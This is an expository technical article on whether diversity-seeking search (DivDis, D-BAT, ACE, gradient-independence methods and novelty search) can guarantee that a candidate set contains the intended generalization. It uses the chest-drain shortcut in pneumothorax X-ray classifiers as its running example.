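# Can diversity-seeking search guarantee coverage of the intended generalization?

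## What it means for a set of hypotheses to contain the intended concept

A machine-learning system learns a rule from labeled examples, but the examples usually fit more than one rule, and these rules can disagree on new inputs. In diversity-seeking search, designers try to address this problem by generating many different rules that all fit the data and then picking one. This works only if the rule they want is among those generated, and it is far from obvious that any search can guarantee that.

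Chest X-rays are the usual example. Doctors commonly treat a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, with a chest drain, a thin tube that shows up clearly on an X-ray, so many images of the disease also show its treatment. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a neural network trained on CXR14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewing the network's mistakes noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no drain, although 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test images had one. The network's AUC (the chance that it scores a random diseased image above a random healthy one, with 0.5 for pure guessing) was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 on cases with a drain and 0.77 on cases without. The cases without a drain matter most, because a pneumothorax can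 kill if untreated but is usually benign once treated.

The intended concept is the rule the designers want, which here is "flag a collapsed lung". "Flag a drain" is a spurious concept because it matches the labels on the source distribution but goes wrong on the target distribution. The source distribution is the kind of X-rays that came with labels for training. The target distribution is the new X-rays the hospital will use the system on, many of them from patients who haven't been treated yet and so have no drain. A hypothesis is any candidate rule that a search finds.

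The problem persists in networks newer than those of 2019. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, built a training set in which three quarters of the diseased patients had a drain and three quarters of the healthy ones did not. A standard network trained on it reached an AUC of 0.995 on test images where drain and disease were both present or both absent, but 0.23, much worse than guessing, on images where only one was present. A classifier built on a large pretrained medical model was also overconfident for patients with drains and underconfident for the rest. There is less evidence on other recent models. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, found an AUC of 0.84 with drains and 0.81 without, and three of the five images they checked by eye showed a drain that the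 annotations had missed.

### What the labels leave open

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) gave the general problem its current name. A training procedure is underspecified when it could return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution but behave differently elsewhere. They trained models that differed only in arbitrary choices, such as the random seed for the starting weights. In every application they tried, the models behaved differently on specially designed tests.

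The severity of the ambiguity depends on how strongly the spurious concept correlates with the intended one. In CXR14 the correlation is incomplete. Some patients have a collapsed lung and no drain, so the labels provide some evidence against the drain rule. But they also provide evidence for it, because a drain indicates that a doctor diagnosed a collapsed lung. D'Amour and colleagues point out that if such a marker carries information the rest of the image lacks, the most accurate predictor on the source distribution has to use it. They call this a structural failure, as distinct from underspecification.

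Under a complete spurious correlation, the two concepts agree on every training example, so the labels fit both equally well. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, treat this as the harder case because the usual remedy, giving extra weight to the exceptions, cannot work when there are none. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) shows that if the available data sources do not differ in how they shift the spurious features, the right features can be unidentifiable even with unlimited data. In the X-ray example from here on, the correlation is complete, so every diseased patient in the training set has a drain and no healthy patient does.

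When several rules fit the training data equally well, which one a network learns depends on inductive bias, the learning algorithm's preference for some hypotheses over others. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, imagine a cat-and-dog classifier whose training photos all have a red top-left pixel. One rule that fits is "cat or dog", and another is "cat or dog, but swap the answers if the pixel is not red". The training data can't distinguish the two, so the classifier learns whichever one the algorithm favors by default.

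Neural networks usually learn the simpler feature by default. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) trained networks on images of a handwritten digit stacked above a car or truck, where either half predicted the label perfectly. The networks used the digit and ignored the vehicle completely, as did ensembles of separately trained networks. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports a way of extracting features from training under which networks do use the vehicle half, so ignoring it reflects a bias rather than an inability.

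Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a formula for the preference. They model a network as choosing the rule $p$ that minimizes

$$L(p) + N \cdot D(p),$$

where $L(p)$ is the number of bits it takes to describe the rule, $N$ the number of training examples, and $D(p)$ the average number of extra bits per example that the rule's imperfect predictions cost. With an incomplete correlation, a large enough $N$ can make it worth paying for a complicated rule that predicts better. With a complete one, $D$ is the same for both rules, so the formula picks the shorter rule at every $N$. If a drain is easier to describe than a collapsed lung, the drain wins forever. (The bias can also protect. Where the spurious cue is the complicated one, networks leave it alone until they have a lot of data.)

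### Generate first, select second

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, use the chest-drain case to motivate a two-stage plan. First, the search produces a candidate set of a handful of hypotheses that all fit the labeled X-rays but differ on unlabeled ones from the target distribution. Then someone selects one of the hypotheses. Their preferred method ranks the unlabeled images by how much the hypotheses disagree about them, has a person label the top few, and keeps the hypothesis that gets the most right. Alternatively, a person can look at which part of the image each hypothesis relies on and keep the one that relies on the lung. In some of their experiments, a single label was enough to select a hypothesis.

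Generating the set is the hard part. The obvious method is to train several networks from different random seeds, but the blog post *Different way classifiers can be diverse* predicts that networks trained this way to tell lions from huskies would all end up as color classifiers, and notes that nothing guarantees otherwise. Two families of methods try to produce more varied hypotheses. One trains an ensemble to disagree by adding a loss term that rewards hypotheses for giving different answers on unlabeled target inputs. The other, novelty search and its quality-diversity relatives, keeps an archive of past candidates and favors new ones that behave differently, as measured by a behavior descriptor that the designers choose.

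Neither family gets any help from the second stage if the first one fails. As Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, put it, selection "cannot make up for" a missing hypothesis, because it can only return something already in the set. A small calculation shows how bad this can get. Suppose that 30% of target X-rays show a collapsed lung and no drain, 10% show a drain and a healthy lung, and in the remaining 60% lung and drain go together as they did in training. (The numbers are invented.) The mix rate, the share of target inputs on which the two concepts disagree, is then 40%. Exactly four rules about lungs and drains fit the training labels:

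| Rule: flag the image if it shows... | Collapsed lung, no drain (30%) | Drain, healthy lung (10%) | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|
| a collapsed lung (intended) | flags | does not flag | 0% |
| a drain | does not flag | flags | 40% |
| both | does not flag | does not flag | 30% |
| either | flags | flags | 10% |

Suppose the search returns the "drain" rule and the "both" rule. They disagree only on images of a healthy lung with a drain, so the disagreement ranking selects those images for the radiologist to label. The "both" rule gets every one of them right and passes selection with a perfect score, but it then misses every untreated patient in the hospital. Labeling sixteen randomly chosen images would have revealed about five errors, enough to warn of the problem, but the search would still have returned no better rule.

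### Containment

The definition needs two ingredients, an error and a tolerance. Write $C$ for the intended concept and $p_T$ for the target distribution. Daniels and colleagues measure the target error of a hypothesis $h$ as the probability that it gives a different answer from the intended concept:

$$\epsilon_T(h) = \Pr_{x \sim p_T}[h(x) \neq C(x)].$$

A candidate set $S$ contains the intended concept at tolerance $\tau$ if its best member is good enough:

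$$\min_{h \in S} \epsilon_T(h) \leq \tau.$$

In the table, the set {drain, both} has a minimum of 30%. The set {drain, either} has a minimum of 10%, so it contains the intended concept at a tolerance of 10% but not at 5%. Using the minimum assumes that someone can identify the best member, which in practice requires the true labels. Experimenters who have those labels report best-of-K accuracy, the accuracy of the best of K hypotheses, as a measure of containment.

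Whether a set contains the intended concept depends heavily on the target distribution. If the lung's condition and the presence of a drain disagree in only 1% of a ward's images, the drain rule has an error of 1%, and a set containing only that rule passes at a 5% tolerance. It meets the definition even though the rule is wrong on every image in that 1%. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues made the same criticism of averages in general: the large group of easy cases hides errors on the small group of dangerous ones. Assessing a set for untreated patients therefore requires computing the error on those patients alone.

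Containing the intended concept also differs from covering a behavior space. Suppose a search describes each classifier by two numbers, the share of men's X-rays it flags and the share of women's, and divides the possible pairs into a grid. It could find a classifier for every cell without finding one that tracks collapsed lungs, because many classifiers flag the same shares of men and women but pick out different people. Conversely, a set whose only member is the disease rule contains the intended concept but fills only one cell. Archive coverage, the share of cells that hold at least one candidate, is informative about containment only if the descriptor separates the intended concept from its rivals.

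### Four strengths of claim

"This search finds the intended concept" can mean at least four things. In the X-ray case they come out as follows.

1. Containment for every problem: whatever rule the hospital has in mind, and whatever X-rays it trains on, the set includes a hypothesis within the tolerance.
2. Containment under stated assumptions: if the intended concept depends only on the lung and the drain, and the unlabeled X-rays include enough patients in whom the two come apart, the set includes such a hypothesis.
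3. Containment with a stated probability: over the random draw of training images and the random start of training, the chance that the set includes such a hypothesis is at least 95%.
4. Containment observed in a share of trials: researchers ran the search 20 times on this data, checked the results against a radiologist's labels, and found such a hypothesis in 18 of the runs.

No set of useful size can contain the intended concept for every problem. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) restates the No Free Lunch result, that no algorithm generalizes well on most functions, and concludes that in practice a learner needs a small class of rules that still contains a good approximation to the true one. Candidate sets need the same balance. A set with every possible labeling of the new X-rays would contain every intended concept, but selecting from it would take as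 many labels as learning the rule from scratch.

Theorems about coverage are possible under certain assumptions, but the results depend heavily on those assumptions. Benoit and colleagues analyze a two-dimensional toy problem in which the first hypothesis is already the spurious concept. With one published loss function, the second hypothesis is exactly the intended concept if the two concepts disagree on all of the unlabeled data, but misses it if they disagree on half. With another, the reverse is true. A designer therefore needs to know how often the concepts disagree on the unlabeled data (the mix rate) to tell which theorem applies.

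Probabilistic claims normally need assumptions too. Aaronson and colleagues prove that if the intended concept depends on only a few features, then with high probability every equally sparse rule that fits enough training examples has a small target error. Containment would then follow automatically, since any such rule would do. But the theorem requires the features used by the intended concept and the fitted rule to have the same joint distribution in the source and target data. The X-rays violate this requirement because the lung and drain features, used by the disease rule and the drain rule, go together in the training data but not in the target data.

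An observed share of trials is evidence about the data set, mix rate and network that the researchers used. Even under those conditions, twenty successes in twenty independent runs are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true failure rate of almost 14%. Runs on one hospital's X-rays, however many, provide little evidence about a second hospital, where the spurious feature may be something other than a drain.

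### Version spaces and committees

Mitchell (1977), in *Version Spaces*, described an algorithm that keeps track of every rule consistent with the examples so far and removes those that conflict with each new one. He applied it in Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules in chemical spectroscopy. If the labels are correct and the program's language can express the intended concept, the set of remaining rules, called the version space, always contains that concept at a tolerance of zero. Mitchell could track the whole set because it had a compact representation. The set of neural networks that fit a collection of X-rays has no such representation, so a modern search can only draw a few samples from it.

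Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky's *Query by Committee* draws a committee at random from the version space, then asks the teacher about an input that half the members classify as positive and half as negative. In a number-guessing game, error falls exponentially with the number of such questions, but much more slowly with random ones. Active learning still uses this principle. For example, the CAL algorithm, discussed in *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* (2026), requests labels only for points on which the surviving hypotheses disagree.

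Unlike a committee, a candidate set must contain the intended concept from the start, because the two-stage plan fixes its candidates before the first target label arrives. Seung and colleagues draw a new committee from the remaining version space after every answer, so a rule that was absent in one round can appear in the next. They also draw uniformly over the version space, whereas retraining a network from a new seed tends to make it learn the same simple feature.

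## How ensembles are trained to disagree

### Why new random seeds are not enough

Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, tested the obvious method, retraining from new random seeds. They used collages of four small pictures: a handwritten digit, a house number, a piece of clothing and a car or truck. Each picture predicted the label in the training collages, so a network could rely on any of them. They trained 32 networks from different seeds and ran the experiment five times. Every network used the handwritten digit and ignored the rest. On test collages where only one of the other pictures was informative, accuracy stayed at about 50%, the rate for guessing. Changing the seed changes where training starts but doesn't remove the bias toward simple features.

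The members of an ensemble can also be alike without all relying on the simplest feature. In a toy problem with three input features, Lee and colleagues found that independently trained networks all used a roughly equal mix of the three, so a candidate set made up of these networks contains no rule based on a single feature.

However, the models that D'Amour and colleagues trained from different seeds did behave differently on their specially designed tests. *Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) discusses a similar case with Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals that a network must classify as tumor or normal. Ten networks trained from different seeds had very different accuracy at new hospitals. But when Teney and colleagues kept one network's features fixed and retrained only the final classifier, new seeds made essentially no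 difference. These findings are consistent if seeds matter when several features are about equally easy to learn, but not when one is much easier than the rest.

Some older ensemble methods reward hypotheses for giving different answers on the training data. This can't work here, because two hypotheses that disagree about a labeled image can't both be right. Ross, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Ensembles of Locally Independent Prediction Models*, tested one such method, negative correlation learning, on small two-dimensional problems. With a weak diversity term the two models were identical, and with a strong one the accuracy of one model fell to chance. At carefully tuned strengths in between, the models shifted their boundaries within the training data but not outside it, which is where a spurious concept and the intended concept differ.

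### Fit the source, disagree on the target

The alternative is to reward disagreement on inputs that have no labels. Benoit and colleagues write the objective that such methods share, for $K$ hypotheses $h_1, \dots, h_K$, as

$$\sum_{i=1}^{K} L_S(h_i) \;+\; \frac{\alpha}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} A_T(h_i, h_j).$$

Here $L_S(h_i)$ is the usual training loss of a hypothesis on the labeled source data, and $A_T(h_i, h_j)$ measures how much two hypotheses agree on unlabeled target data. The agreement term is averaged over all pairs and weighted by $\alpha$. Training minimizes the whole sum, so the ideal outcome is a set of hypotheses that all predict the source labels correctly but make different predictions on the target data.

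The number and choice of unlabeled images limit which hypotheses can be distinguished. Lee and colleagues treat two hypotheses as equivalent if they assign the same label to every unlabeled image. With ten images and two classes, there are at most $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ distinguishable hypotheses, however many networks there are. If the hospital's unlabeled X-rays include no untreated patients and no healthy patients with a drain, the lung rule and the drain rule are equivalent, and no choice of $A_T$ can separate them.

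Three published methods fill in $A_T$ differently, and the difference comes down to how much disagreement they reward.

### DivDis: make the answers independent

Lee and colleagues call their method DivDis, short for "Diversify and Disambiguate". It trains one network with several heads. The heads share a backbone, which turns an image into a list of features, and each head turns those features into its own answer. Every head learns the source labels. On target images, DivDis minimizes the mutual information between each pair of heads:

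$$A_T(h_i, h_j) = \sum_{a,b} p_{ij}(a,b) \, \ln \frac{p_{ij}(a,b)}{p_i(a)\, p_j(b)}.$$

The symbol $p_{ij}(a,b)$ is the share of target images on which head $i$ answers $a$ and head $j$ answers $b$, and $p_i(a)$ is the share on which head $i$ answers $a$, whatever head $j$ answers. The method estimates these shares from a batch of images.

Suppose each of two heads flags 50 of 100 target X-rays. If the heads always agree, their mutual information is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. If they disagree on 50 images, with 25 images in each of the four combinations of answers, it is zero, because one head's answer gives no information about the other's. If they disagree on all 100, it is 0.69 again, because one head's answer is always the opposite of the other's.

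Lee and colleagues designed DivDis to penalize total disagreement as heavily as total agreement. A head that reversed another head's answers on the target images would disagree with it everywhere but would rely on the same features. If the first head detected drains, for example, the reversed head would also be detecting drains.

Mutual information alone has an easy way out. A head that answers "healthy" for every target image has zero mutual information with every other head, because a constant answer carries no information. DivDis therefore has an optional penalty on each head's overall mix of answers,

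$$R(h_i) = \sum_a p_i(a) \ln \frac{p_i(a)}{q(a)},$$

where $q(a)$ is the share of target images that the designers expect to belong to class $a$. The full objective is

$$\sum_i L_S(h_i) + \lambda_1 \sum_{i \neq j} A_T(h_i, h_j) + \lambda_2 \sum_i R(h_i),$$

with weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$. If $q$ is half and half, a head that flags nobody pays a penalty of 0.69, and one that flags 40% of patients pays only 0.02.

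Lee and colleagues suggest setting $q$ to the proportions in the source data when designers expect the target proportions to be similar, and they found that DivDis is not very sensitive to the choice. Source proportions could still mislead in a hospital. If half of the training patients have a collapsed lung but only one in twenty patients on the ward does, the correct rule gets a penalty of 0.49, not much less than the penalty for a head that flags nobody.

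The more basic assumption is that the concepts are statistically independent on the target data. If a share $u$ of target patients have a collapsed lung, a share $v$ have a drain, and the two are independent, the rules disagree on $u(1-v) + (1-u)v$ of the images. This is 50% when both shares are one half, and 38% when they are 30% and 20%. Real drains are unlikely to be independent of real collapsed lungs, so designers would have to choose the unlabeled X-rays with some care.

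### D-BAT: disagree about every image

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, introduced D-BAT, for "Diversity-By-disAgreement Training". It uses separate networks and trains them one after another. The first learns the source labels in the ordinary way. The second learns the same labels while paying a penalty for agreeing with the first on unlabeled images. With $p_1(x)$ and $p_2(x)$ as the probabilities that the two networks give to class 1 on image $x$, the penalty for that image is

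$$-\ln\big[\,p_1(x)\,(1 - p_2(x)) + (1 - p_1(x))\,p_2(x)\,\big].$$

The expression in brackets is the probability that the networks give different answers if each samples its answer from its own predicted probabilities. The penalty reaches zero only when they are certain to differ. For a third network, the penalty is averaged over the first two, and so on for later networks. For problems with many classes, the method takes the class that one network predicts and groups all the others as "not that class".

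D-BAT trains the second hypothesis to be the rule that fits the source data perfectly but disagrees most with the first hypothesis on the target data. This objective comes from a worst-case argument. If the intended concept also fits the source data perfectly, the first hypothesis's target error, which is its rate of disagreement with that concept, can't be higher than its rate of disagreement with this most different rule.

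In the hospital from the earlier table, the drain rule disagrees with the "both" rule on 10% of target images, with the "either" rule on 30%, and with the lung rule on 40%. If these four rules were the only possibilities and the first network had learned the drain rule, the most different rule would be the lung rule, which is the one the hospital wants. But a network can express far more than four rules. Suppose the target X-rays come from a scanner that prints a small mark in the corner. The rule "flag a drain, but swap the answers if there is a mark" fits every training image and disagrees with the drain rule on every target image, so it scores perfectly on D-BAT's objective without using any information about the lungs. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that the method fails to produce diverse features when telling source data from target data is easier than learning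 another feature.

Taken literally, the loss assumes that the concepts give opposite answers on every target image, a mix rate of 100%. The weight $\alpha$ softens this assumption, but it is hard to choose. Pagliardini and colleagues used values from 1 down to one millionth. They found that larger networks needed smaller weights because such networks can more easily disagree in ways unrelated to the features that matter. Smaller weights also worked better when the unlabeled data resembled the source data, because too much pressure to disagree with a good first network makes the second one wrong.

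The D-BAT paper also tests training both networks at once, and advises against it. Joint training was unstable, and in a toy problem it found two relatively simple rules that were still more complex than the pair found by training in sequence. It missed the simplest rule, which may be the intended one. But Daniels and colleagues point out a drawback of training in sequence. If no feature is much simpler than the others, the first network tends to learn a blend of them, and disagreeing with a blend may not produce a clean concept. D-BAT therefore works best when the simplicity bias is strong, which is also when an ordinary ensemble fails worst.

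The unlabeled images can come from outside the target distribution, but they must combine features in ways the source data don't. When the task was to tell cars from trucks, with each picture paired with a handwritten digit, Pagliardini and colleagues also ran D-BAT with unlabeled pictures of frogs, cats and other things that appear in neither the training nor the test set. In a two-dimensional toy problem, they used no outside data and instead searched near each training point for places where the two models could disagree. They report that this fails for images, where tiny changes to the pixels are usually enough to make deep networks disagree.

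Pagliardini and colleagues call mutual information "theoretically the wrong measure" because it treats two hypotheses that give opposite answers everywhere as not diverse at all. Lee and colleagues wanted that behavior. Which side is right seems to depend on the data. If every patient in the target data has either a drain or a collapsed lung, but never both, the lung rule is the drain rule reversed, and DivDis penalizes the pair it should find. If drains and collapsed lungs mostly occur together, D-BAT rewards disagreement that the true concepts don't have. In a toy problem from Benoit and colleagues, D-BAT's loss succeeds at a mix rate of 100% and DivDis's at 50%.

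### ACE: disagree about a chosen few

Daniels and colleagues designed ACE, the "Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation", to avoid fixing the amount of disagreement in advance. The designer supplies a lower bound $\bar r$ on the share of target images where the concepts disagree, rather than an exact mix rate. ACE then encourages disagreement only on the images where it is most plausible.

A disagreement group is a combination of answers in which at least two heads differ. Two heads have two such groups: (1,0), where head 1 answers 1 and head 2 answers 0, and (0,1), the reverse. In general, $F$ heads have $2^F - 2$ groups. By default, ACE splits the bound evenly among the groups, and $\bar r_g$ is the bound for group $g$. Training on a batch of $N$ unlabeled images then goes as follows.

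1. For each image $x$ and group $g$, multiply together the probabilities that the heads give to that group's answers. The product $p_g(x)$ is the probability that the image belongs to the group, according to the current heads.
2. For each group, pick the $k_g = \lfloor N \bar r_g \rfloor$ images with the highest $p_g(x)$.
3. Use the group's answers as pseudo-labels for those images, which means training each head as if its answer in that group were the correct label.
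4. Pick again at the next batch, since the heads have changed.

Writing $g_j$ for the answer that group $g$ assigns to head $j$, the loss on target data is

$$\sum_g \frac{\lambda_g}{k_g} \sum_{x \,\in\, \text{top } k_g} \sum_j -\ln p_j(g_j \mid x),$$

where $p_j(g_j \mid x)$ is the probability that head $j$ gives to that answer and $\lambda_g$ is a weight for the group. Heads that already lean apart on an image become more confident in their differing answers. Everything outside the top $k_g$ contributes nothing.

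Daniels and colleagues use batches of 64 unlabeled inputs, so at a bound of 0.1 each of two groups gets only three inputs per batch. The bound starts at zero, where ACE is an ordinary ensemble, and rises steadily during training.

Splitting the bound evenly is risky when one kind of disagreement is rare. One data set contains photographs of faces that a network must sort by hair color, which gender predicts perfectly in training. One disagreement group makes up 49% of the target images and the other 1%. Splitting a bound of 0.1 evenly would require 5% of the images to be of the rare kind, five times as many as there are. For such cases, ACE has a variant that ranks all image-group pairs together and takes the most probable ones, regardless of group. A designer who knows that one kind of disagreement never happens can also drop that group.

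ACE assumes less than DivDis or D-BAT about how the concepts relate. It needs a bound that does not exceed the true rate, and if that holds for each group, the true concepts achieve the lowest possible loss. A very low bound is more likely to meet this condition, but it lets the heads agree on most of the images where the concepts differ. Daniels and colleagues propose running ACE with several bounds and keeping the highest one that doesn't sharply raise the loss on held-out data. They defined "sharply" partly by looking at the true answers, so the definition may not carry over to a problem where those answers are unknown.

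ACE relies on two further assumptions that are harder to check. The first is that human concepts have their boundaries in regions with little data, because training on pseudo-labels pushes each head's boundary away from the chosen images and into such regions. Daniels and colleagues appeal here to the "natural abstractions hypothesis", roughly the idea that different learners end up with the same concepts because the world is organized that way. The second is that the heads initially disagree about a relevant feature, because the method amplifies whatever disagreement they begin with. If they begin by disagreeing about image brightness, ACE can make them disagree about it confidently. Daniels and colleagues list as a limitation that heads may learn to disagree because of unrelated features as long as they still do well on the source data.

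### Ten images under three losses

The methods treat the same images differently, as an example with invented probabilities shows. Two heads each classify ten unlabeled X-rays, where class 1 means a collapsed lung.

| Image | Head 1: probability of class 1 | Head 2: probability of class 1 | Group (1,0) | Group (0,1) | D-BAT loss | ACE pseudo-labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.63 | 0.03 | 0.42 | 1 and 0 |
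| B | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0 and 1 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.69 | none |
| Four others | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 each | 0.05 each | 2.35 each | none |
| Three others | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 each | 0.05 each | 2.35 each | none |

For image A, head 1 gives class 1 a probability of 0.9 and head 2 gives class 0 a probability of $1 - 0.3 = 0.7$. The probability of group (1,0) is therefore $0.9 \times 0.7 = 0.63$, and that of group (0,1) is $0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.03$. D-BAT's loss doesn't depend on which head predicts which class, so it adds the two probabilities and takes the negative logarithm, which gives $-\ln(0.66) \approx 0.42$.

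With a mix-rate bound of 0.2, ACE allots 0.1 of the ten images, or one image, to each group. Image A has the highest probability for (1,0) and image B for (0,1). ACE trains head 1 to answer 1 on A and 0 on B, and head 2 to do the opposite. It computes its loss from only these two images. With both group weights set to 1, the loss is $-\ln(0.63) - \ln(0.42) \approx 1.33$.

D-BAT's loss over the ten images is about 18.2, and nine tenths of it comes from the seven images on which the heads confidently agree, which ACE ignores. (D-BAT would actually hold the first network fixed and adjust only the second.) If those seven patients each have both a collapsed lung and a drain or neither, the true concepts also agree on their images, and only the source loss and a small $\alpha$ keep D-BAT from making its networks disagree on them.

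DivDis averages the heads' probabilities over the ten images, which gives an expected disagreement rate of 24% and mutual information of 0.14. To be independent while flagging as many images as they do now, the heads would have to disagree on 49%. So on the same ten X-rays, DivDis's loss favors disagreement on about five images, D-BAT's on all ten, and ACE's on at least two.

### Different gradients instead of different answers

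Other methods use no target data, so they avoid the question of how much the hypotheses should disagree on it. They compare how the hypotheses respond to small changes in the training inputs. They do this with the input gradient $\nabla h(x)$, which gives the direction in which a small change to input $x$ raises the hypothesis's output fastest.

Ross and colleagues start from the following condition. Two hypotheses are "locally independent" at $x$ if moving $x$ in the direction that changes one output the most leaves the other output unchanged. For a small step $\varepsilon$ along the gradient of $h_j$, the other hypothesis changes by about

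$$h_i(x + \varepsilon \nabla h_j(x)) - h_i(x) \approx \varepsilon \, \nabla h_i(x) \cdot \nabla h_j(x),$$

which is zero when the two gradients are at right angles. Their method adds a penalty to the source loss of each hypothesis:

$$\lambda \sum_{i \neq j} \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_S}\big[\cos^2(\nabla h_i(x), \nabla h_j(x))\big].$$

The average is over source inputs $x \sim p_S$ only, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight. If an X-ray consisted of two numbers, one for the lung and one for the drain, a linear rule that used only the lung number and another that used only the drain number would have gradients at right angles, so their squared cosine would be 0. A rule that weighted both numbers equally would have a squared cosine of 0.5 with either rule, and two copies of the drain rule would have a squared cosine of 1. On four of the five benchmark data sets that Ross and colleagues tried,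 networks retrained from new seeds had a squared cosine of about 1 with each other, and on the fifth it was 0.9.

The 2021 paper by Teney and colleagues explains why a penalty on the training data can change behavior elsewhere. A hypothesis's output at a new point is roughly its output at a nearby training point plus the slope times the distance moved. The labels fix the output at the training point, so it is the same for every hypothesis. The penalty makes the slopes differ, so the outputs diverge as inputs move away from the training data. Because this is a linear approximation, we can infer little from it about target images that are far from every training image.

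Unlike the version by Ross and colleagues, theirs uses the plain dot product of the gradients, which can fall when the gradients shrink as well as when they become less aligned. Theirs can also take the gradients with respect to features from a shared extractor instead of the raw pixels. Pagliardini and colleagues object that no hypothesis can then use a feature the extractor has discarded.

A bigger difficulty is that images have thousands of pixels, and so thousands of directions at right angles to one another. One hypothesis could rely on one pixel of the drain and another on the pixel next to it. Their gradients would be orthogonal, but both would be drain detectors. Teney and colleagues found much the same thing in their 2022 work on the collages. With the independence penalty alone, each hypothesis relied on one or a few pixels, and it took far more than 32 hypotheses before any used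 features beyond the digit. Pagliardini and colleagues also had this problem when they tried the 2021 method with two heads on images of stacked digits. Neither head captured either digit particularly well, although they acknowledge that more heads might have helped.

The 2022 paper's remedy is to rule out gradients that point toward unnatural images. Natural images fill only a small part of the space of all possible pixel grids, a surface known as the data manifold. The method learns an approximation of this surface and penalizes

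$$\big\lVert \text{proj}(\nabla h(x)) - \nabla h(x) \big\rVert^2,$$

the squared distance between a hypothesis's gradient and the projection of that gradient onto the surface. Changing one pixel on its own leads off the surface, while changing a whole digit into another stays on it.

Learning the surface requires unlabeled images, ideally of the kind expected at test time. For the collages, Teney and colleagues used the training and test images together, which covered every combination of the four pictures. This partly brings back the need for target data, but the method uses them only to learn which variations are natural, and it requires no assumption about how often the concepts disagree on them. The surface also limits how many hypotheses can be mutually independent. Teney and colleagues estimated that the collages vary in about 24 dimensions, and the method stopped working well with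 more than 24 hypotheses.

None of this guarantees that the set contains a good rule, as Teney and colleagues acknowledge in the 2021 paper. They add that if there are too few hypotheses, one may mix robust features with spurious ones. A robust rule that needs several features may instead be split across hypotheses if there are too many, leaving none accurate enough alone. The 2022 version can sometimes recombine the pieces. It takes the two hypotheses that do best on labeled data from outside the source distribution, trains a new network on the parts of the input that either of them uses, and repeats this as long as accuracy improves, usually two or three times. The resulting rule need not have been among the original candidates, so this is a partial exception to the principle that selection can't make up for a missing hypothesis, but it requires the additional labeled data.

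## How novelty search and quality-diversity search work

Disagreement training follows gradients, so it needs a loss that changes smoothly with a network's weights. The second family of methods comes from evolutionary search, which only needs a way to run a candidate and measure what it does.

An evolutionary search starts with a population of random candidates. Each has a genome, a list of numbers that defines it, such as the weights of a network. The search scores every candidate with a fitness function, copies the best ones with small random changes (mutations), and repeats this for many generations. Some versions also combine the genomes of two parents (crossover).

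### Deception

The fitness function usually measures how close a candidate comes to a goal. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, argue that rewarding this closeness can lead a search into dead ends, a problem researchers call deception. They compare it to a Chinese finger trap, where the fingers must first be pushed together to come free, even though pulling them apart seems like the obvious solution.

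Lehman and Stanley's main example is a simulated robot finding its way through a maze. If fitness is the robot's final distance from the exit, a robot stuck in a dead end next to the exit scores better than one that has covered the first half of the correct route. The search keeps copying the stuck robot, and any mutation that makes it turn back lowers its score. Novelty search instead rewards robots for ending up where no earlier robot has, regardless of how far that is from the exit. In the harder of their two mazes, novelty search solved the task in 39 of 40 runs, compared with 3 of 40 for the search that rewarded closeness to the exit.

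X-ray classifiers have a related problem when the spurious correlation is complete. The drain rule already has perfect accuracy on the source data, so selecting for fitness doesn't move the search away from it. Rewarding novelty does, but it doesn't determine when the search should stop. Lehman and Stanley decide that by checking whether each robot has reached the exit. A hospital has no such check for the lung rule, so it has to stop after a fixed number of candidates and keep the ones it has found.

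### The novelty search loop

Novelty search replaces the fitness score with a novelty score and otherwise works like any evolutionary search:

1. Run each candidate in the population and record what it does.
2. Summarize the record as a behavior descriptor $b(x)$. For the maze robot, this is the pair of coordinates where it stops.
3. Compute each candidate's novelty, which is its mean distance to its $k$ nearest neighbors $v_1, \dots, v_k$ in the current population and the archive:

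$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{dist}\big(b(x), b(v_i)\big).$$

4. Add a candidate to the archive if its novelty exceeds a threshold $\rho_{\min}$.
5. Copy and mutate the most novel candidates to make the next population, then return to step 1.

Suppose that the archive holds three robots, which stopped at (0, 0), (0, 3) and (4, 0), and that $k = 2$ and $\rho_{\min} = 3$. In the next generation, robot A stops at (4, 3). Its two nearest neighbors are 3 and 4 units away, so its novelty is 3.5. Robot B stops at (0, 1), which is 1 and 2 units from its nearest neighbors, so its novelty is 1.5. Only A enters the archive. If a later robot stops at (4, 4), it is now 1 unit from A and 4 from the robot at (4, 0), and scores 2.5. Without A in the archive it would have scored about 4.1. The archive therefore makes it less rewarding to go back to places that the search has already visited.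 (In their maze experiments, Lehman and Stanley used squared distances.)

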